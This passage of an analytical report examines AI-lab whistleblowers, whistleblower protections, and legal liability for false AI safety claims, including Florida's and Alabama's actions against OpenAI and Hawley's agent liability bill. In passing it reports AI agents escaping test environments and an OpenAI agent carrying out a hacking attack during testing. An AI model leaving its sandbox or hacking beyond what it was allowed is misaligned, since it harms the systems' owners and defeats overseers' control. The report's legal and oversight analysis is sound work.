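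Within days of the firings, OpenAI's witness in New York, Morgan Dwyer, was asked about them. According to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, she said she was not involved and did not know whether they were over sharing information, then cited the company's "strong internal policies" against retaliation. Like SpaceXAI's witness later that month, she lacked information that her company had.

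### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining for about three years, first at OpenAI and from May 2026 at Anthropic. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he raised his concerns with managers and considered moving to a safety role. In September he resigned, writing that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that can improve itself. He did not accuse Anthropic of hiding an incident.

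Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). A current senior employee has no obvious reason to exaggerate the company's failings, but his agreement confirms only that Coxon's fear is not eccentric.

Coxon also found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Anthropic did not immediately comment, though its leaders had given similar warnings about uncontrolled models and called for the industry to slow down.

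At the New York hearing on 5 October, Coxon told the council, "We do not know how to control any AI system yet." He said a kill switch might help in the short term but would probably not be enough, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. This was expert opinion rather than evidence about a particular decision. A committee could learn more by asking him which safety work a deadline had cut short, if he could answer without breaking his duty of confidence.

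### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim's case has the most specific allegations of the three. He joined xAI, now SpaceXAI, in 2024 and led work on research tools for the later stages of training. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, fired him in September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to give company leaders a safety presentation. In June 2026 Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in California for retaliation and wrongful discharge, according to CNA's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*.

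According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, the lawsuit alleges that Ba ignored Elon Musk's instructions on safety testing and said he would rather release an unsafe model than a poor one. It also alleges that Ba misrepresented metrics for a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid an audit under EU rules, and that Musk had to intervene.

Kim lost his job before SB 53 took effect, and California's older law might not have protected him for warning only that Grok was dangerous. That may explain why he alleges in his complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that the company would commit unlawful acts.

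Neither company commented when Kim sued, which is normal in litigation and isn't an admission. Kim has interests of his own, since he wants damages and now runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on these risks. His claim about the EU metrics is the easiest to check, because the European Commission can demand the records.

| Account | Undisputed, or confirmed by others | Disputed, or resting on one side's word |
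|---|---|---|
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | OpenAI checked their phones and fired them; Korbak worked with METR on the company's behalf | Whether they mishandled secrets, and whether their safety work was the real reason |
| Coxon | He worked at both companies; Hubinger agreed with his warning | Whether the companies are reckless, and how likely a loss of control is |
| Kim | Grok likened itself to Hitler in 2025, and xAI apologised | Why Ba fired him, what Ba said, the EU metrics and the number of safety staff |

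### One misleading sentence

Suppose an engineer runs safety trials for a large developer. The system card for its new model says, "In our trials, the model never crossed our threshold for help with biological weapons." She knows that the model crossed it in one of the five trials, and that her manager left that trial out.

She should first consider an innocent explanation, such as a fault that made the trial invalid. If she still thinks the sentence is misleading, her protection depends on where she works and whom she tells. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* distinguishes between telling an employer, a government body and the public. The table adds a separate row for legislators.

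| Whom she tells | California | Elsewhere in the US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Depends on the state, or on a link to investor fraud at a listed company | Protected if she reasonably believes someone's safety is likely to be in danger |
| A regulator or attorney general | Protected | SEC, if she suspects investor fraud; New York law also covers public dangers | Protected if the body is on an official list for that subject |
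| A legislator | Clearest if she testifies to an official inquiry | Congress, for investor fraud at a listed company; elected bodies under New York law | MPs, for subjects that other listed bodies cover |
| METR or a journalist | No specific protection | No specific protection | Only under stricter conditions |

In California, she can tell the attorney general. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the sentence may be illegal, and the older law would protect any employee who reported it, even one with no safety role.

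In Texas, she would be protected for the same sentence only if another law covered it. If her employer is a listed company such as Meta, she could argue that it misled investors about a serious risk, and report it to the SEC or a member of Congress. New York's general whistleblower law is broader and covers a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even without a violation. Federal law lets her reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if she does so solely to report a suspected legal violation.

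In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects employees who report dangers to health and safety, even if no one has broken a law, and it voids any contract term that would stop a protected report. But the danger must be "likely", which an appeal tribunal has interpreted as more probable than not. That test is hard to meet for a catastrophe with a small chance of happening. To be protected when she goes to a journalist, an employee must generally have told her employer or a listed body first, or fear retaliation or a cover-up. She must also show that going to the press was reasonable.

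She would also struggle to find the right official, because Britain has no AI regulator to put on the list. The closest match may be the Health and Safety Executive, which covers dangers to the public from work but has no particular expertise in testing language models.

Kokotajlo was among the former employees who spoke to MPs in October, according to the UK Parliament running order. They told the committee that contracts and money still discourage staff from raising concerns, and its November report called for protected channels, according to the Society for Computers & Law (SCL). If Parliament creates the regulator the committee wants, ministers could add it to the list, and the engineer could take her five results to someone who can understand them.

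## What happens if a safety claim is false?

An engineer who can prove that a system card is misleading still has to find a law that the company broke. California's SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk, and the EU can fine a company for misleading the European Commission. Older laws against deceiving customers and investors cover many other safety claims, and some could cost a company far more than SB 53.

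These laws protect buyers, not legislatures. A letter to a senator isn't an advertisement, so consumer law usually applies only if the company makes the same claim to customers. Securities law may cover a letter that becomes public, because investors can read it too. (Lying to Congress can be a separate crime.)

### Deceiving customers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC must show that a company said, did or left out something likely to mislead customers who were acting reasonably. It must also show that the deception was material, meaning likely to affect what customers bought or how they used it. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

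The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A developer that claims, without checking, that its model resists hackers can break the law even if the claim turns out to be true.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can order the company to stop, then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. State attorneys general can often seek penalties straight away. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, which covers some false safety claims.

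### Deceiving investors

An investor who sues a company for fraud must prove that a false statement was material, that the investor relied on it and that it caused a loss. A statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the overall picture. The investor must also prove intent, which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or, in most courts, was reckless about whether it was true. Before getting access to the company's documents, the investor must set out facts that point to intent, which is hard without help from an insider.

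Reliance means the investor acted on the statement. For shares that trade on a large public market, courts presume reliance because the price reflects what the company has said publicly, so an investor who never read the system card can still sue over a false claim in it.

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company does not violate the main rule against securities fraud by saying nothing, but can violate it if an omission makes something it did say misleading. A company may therefore be liable if it publishes four of its five weapons trials and hides the fifth, even though it might not have been liable for publishing none.

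The fraud rules already applied to Anthropic as a private company, because they cover private share sales too. Since its listing in November 2026, people who buy its shares on the exchange can also use the presumption of reliance. Anthropic also had to register its shares with the SEC. Buyers can sue over a material falsehood in the registration documents without proving intent, and the company is liable even if the error was honest.

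Suppose a company sells 500 million shares at $80 each and states in its prospectus that none of its agents has ever left a test environment. An escape then comes to light, and the price falls to $72. Buyers could claim up to $8 a share, or $4 billion, minus any part of the fall that the company can show had another cause. California's maximum fine for one false statement is $1 million.

Google's parent company and Meta were listed on the stock market long before Anthropic. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, listed in June 2026, and OpenAI confidentially filed to go public the same month, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026).

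### Why vague praise is safe

Neither consumer law nor securities law punishes puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when it stood alone. The rule is sensible because no judge can determine which pizza is better, and companies could hardly advertise if every boast risked a lawsuit.

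The rule gives even honest companies a reason to be vague about safety. If the company in the example is 95% sure that no agent has escaped, saying in its prospectus that none has creates a 5% chance of a $4 billion claim, an expected cost of $200 million. Saying that it "takes safety extremely seriously" costs nothing. A lawyer reviewing the draft will therefore tend to remove the specific claim, even though it is more informative to investors.

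Context can turn praise into a factual claim. The same court found that the pizza slogan became one when the company used it beside advertisements attacking a rival's sauce and dough. What the company knows also matters. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, Boeing called the aircraft "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", although an internal review had already found a safety problem in the aircraft's flight-control software. In September 2022, Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive paid $1 million to settle the SEC's charges that they had misled investors.

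### Three statements put to the test

The table applies these rules to three invented statements by an AI developer.

| Statement | What would make it false? | Consumer law | Securities law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety is core to everything we do" | Almost nothing that anyone could prove | Probably puffery | Probably puffery |
| "We test every model before release" | One model released without tests | Deceptive if customers would care, even without intent | Fraud if investors would care and the speaker knew or was reckless |
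| "No agent left its test environment this year" | One escape | Deceptive if customers would care, even without intent | The same test for fraud, but no proof of intent needed if it is in the registration documents |

A Florida court may have to rule on a statement very close to the first one. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes the company's line that safety "is thus core to our mission". The state argues that this line and advertisements telling parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers together misled people about the product, though the line looks like puffery on its own.

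The words "test", "model" and "release" in the second statement all leave room for argument. In 2025, Google and British lawmakers disagreed about whether an experimental version open to the public counted as a deployment. A developer could also run a one-hour test and say that its statement was literally true. That would be a weak defence, because the FTC looks at the overall impression a statement gives, and a reasonable customer would expect a test serious enough to stop a release.

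Timing matters most for the third statement. Suppose an agent escapes in April and the company discovers it in July, much as happened with Anthropic's earliest incident. If the company makes the statement in June, the statement is false but the company doesn't know it. This would probably not be securities fraud unless the company had been reckless, for example by not checking any records first. The FTC could still call the statement deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for it. If the company repeats the statement in August, it can no longer claim that it didn't know about the escape.

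Customers would also have to care. A hospital choosing an agent to run on its network would want to know about escapes, but a student using a chatbot for essays might not.

A careful lawyer would change the third statement to "We are not aware of any agent leaving its test environment this year". That would have been true in June, but it reveals much less, because a company that never checks can truthfully say it every year. Lawmakers who hear this wording should ask which records the company searched.

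### Small fines for small companies

American regulators have already brought cases over exaggerated claims about AI, but mostly against small companies and for modest sums.

| Date | Who acted | Company and claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | SEC | Delphia and Global Predictions, investment advisers that overstated their use of AI | $400,000 in total |
| September 2024 | Texas attorney general | Pieces Technologies, which advertised a very low error rate for its hospital software | Limits on future claims, no fine |
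| September 2024 | FTC | DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" without testing it against human lawyers | $193,000 |
| November 2024 | FTC | Evolv, which sold AI weapons scanners to schools | Some schools could cancel their contracts, no fine |
| January 2025 | FTC | accessiBe, which said its AI tool could make any website accessible to disabled people | $1 million |

Evolv's case came closest to involving a safety claim. The FTC alleged that its scanners had missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. None of these companies trains frontier models, and fines of this size would be negligible for a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

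The case of the oil company BP is a better guide to what a false incident figure could cost. In 2010 BP told investors that its damaged well in the Gulf of Mexico was leaking up to 5,000 barrels a day, although its own staff had much higher estimates. In 2012 it agreed to plead guilty to obstructing Congress over the size of the leak, and to pay $525 million to settle the SEC's case.

Florida brought the first state lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. International Business Times Australia's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* lists ten counts, four of them for deceptive and unfair trade practices and one for fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The total would depend on how the court counted violations. If a million Floridians saw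 one misleading advertisement, the court could count it as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $10,000, or in theory as a million violations, with a maximum of $10 billion.

The suit is mainly about harm to people who use ChatGPT, but it also covers ChatGPT's alleged role in a mass shooting, for which OpenAI denies responsibility. It does not cover escaped agents, which OpenAI disclosed seven weeks later. In September, Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge had returned the case to state court.

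Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). It would also bar the company from marketing ChatGPT as "safe, accurate, or reliable", according to The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk'* (2026). Banning those words would remove some puffery, but it could also stop OpenAI from making a safety claim it can prove. An order to publish the evidence behind each claim would be more useful to customers.

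### Alabama's sixteen requests

Alabama's investigation began with an incident rather than an advertisement. On 20 August 2026, the state's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, with answers due on 14 September, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The state issued the subpoena under section 8-19-9 of the Code of Alabama to investigate possible deceptive trade practices.

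The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests. It orders OpenAI to name everyone involved in the attack or the test that led to it, describe its safety measures, and hand over all related documents. It also demands all documents on any other unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI model. Those records could supply much of the count that House Democrats had requested but not received.

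The instructions make it harder for OpenAI to avoid answering than a lawmaker's letter does. If OpenAI has no documents on a subject, it must say so. If it doesn't know an answer, it must name whoever does. It must also list anything it withholds as legally privileged, explain who destroyed any missing document, when and why, and include a sworn statement with its reply.

OpenAI could reasonably object to parts of the subpoena. Several requests have no time limit, and the demand for "all documents" about safety policies could include most of what its safety staff have ever written. The Next Web points out that no request mentions Alabama's consumers and that the subpoena states no penalty. The requests also don't cover OpenAI's advertisements or public safety claims. Alabama may find proof of careless testing, but to win a deception case it would have to connect that carelessness to something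 OpenAI told the public.

Two days after the deadline, Katherine Robertson, who was leading the investigation, said the state "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). OpenAI may still have been complying, because companies often deliver large sets of documents in stages. Robertson, who was also running for attorney general, said the state would find out what had happened before deciding on further legal action.

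Alabama was not alone, as Lyn reports that 42 attorneys general had subpoenaed OpenAI in June for records on subjects including its advertising and its models. OpenAI replied that it took their concerns "seriously" and intended to "engage constructively", which is too vague for a court to find false.

### Hawley's bill on reckless agents

Senator Josh Hawley wants developers to pay for the damage their agents do, whether or not they lied about the risk. He outlined a bill in late September 2026 and argued for it at his hearing on the 30th. By the next day he had introduced it with Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

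The AI Agent Accountability Act would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That law mostly covers people who break into computers on purpose, so it is a poor fit for an agent that does so without being told to. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, people or companies that knowingly run an agent would be liable if it recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop them.

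Before the bill appeared, MeriTalk reported that Hawley described his target as companies that design agents "in a reckless fashion". The bill seems stricter on developers than that, because it covers those who have "reason to know" of a danger and fail to take reasonable care. That is close to ordinary negligence, a low standard of fault for a crime that, according to Murphy, could send executives to prison.

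OpenAI would have struggled to defend itself under such a law. It was testing its agents' hacking ability, so it had reason to know that they could hack. The dispute would have been over whether its safeguards were reasonable, and its own security systems had twice flagged suspicious activity while the tests continued.

An earlier bill by Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would classify AI systems as products, so that people injured by them could sue as they might over a faulty car (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Developers dispute that classification. In October, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The argument has some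 logic, because a chatbot produces text and courts have generally not treated the ideas in a book as a product.

### Does liability make companies careful or quiet?

Hawley predicted that companies facing liability would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train agents. For example, suppose a $5 million safeguard would remove a 10% chance of $100 million in damage to other people. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents an expected loss of $10 million, but a company that never pays for the damage saves money by skipping it. Making the company liable for the damage gives it a financial reason to buy the safeguard.

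Lawsuits can also reveal private records that a legislator's letter would not. In May 2026, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI forced Greg Brockman, the company's president, to read entries from his personal diary to a jury. Florida quoted the diary in its complaint less than a month later.

Other executives are likely to conclude that they shouldn't keep diaries. Companies can also limit the written evidence their employees create, as Google did. In August 2024, the federal judge who ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in search described how the company trained employees to avoid words that might look bad in court. Google also deleted many internal chats after 24 hours by default. Companies delete chats for ordinary reasons too, including privacy, but the judge was struck by how hard Google had worked to avoid leaving a paper trail.

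The same habits would be dangerous at an AI developer, where safety depends on engineers reporting odd behaviour before anyone understands it. Alabama's subpoena adds to the problem by demanding the name of everyone at OpenAI who ever raised a concern about the safety of model testing. Investigators need those witnesses, and the 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August asked it not to punish whistleblowers. But an engineer who expects to be named may mention a worry in person instead of putting it in an email.

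Hawley's bill could also discourage companies from testing their models. A system card reporting that a model is skilled at hacking would help to prove that the developer knew of the danger. The words "reason to know" limit this effect, because a company could not escape liability just by declining to test an obviously capable model. Companies would still have some incentive not to test, because a published test result is much better evidence than a prosecutor's argument about what a company should have realised.

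Whether liability makes a company put less in writing depends largely on what the other side has to prove. An investor suing for fraud must show what the company's executives knew, so missing records help the company. Under the FTC's rule, a company that says it tests every model needs evidence that it did, so missing records hurt its case. Legislators who want both liability and good records could apply the FTC's approach to safety claims generally. A developer would then have to keep the evidence for each claim, and a court could treat missing evidence as a sign that the claim had no basis.

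Congress could also protect early incident reports from AI developers. American law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although victims can still sue and prove the facts in other ways. With the same protection, an engineer could send the government a first guess about a cause within days, and it could not be used as evidence in such a lawsuit. The protection should not cover the underlying logs or a report that the company knew was false.
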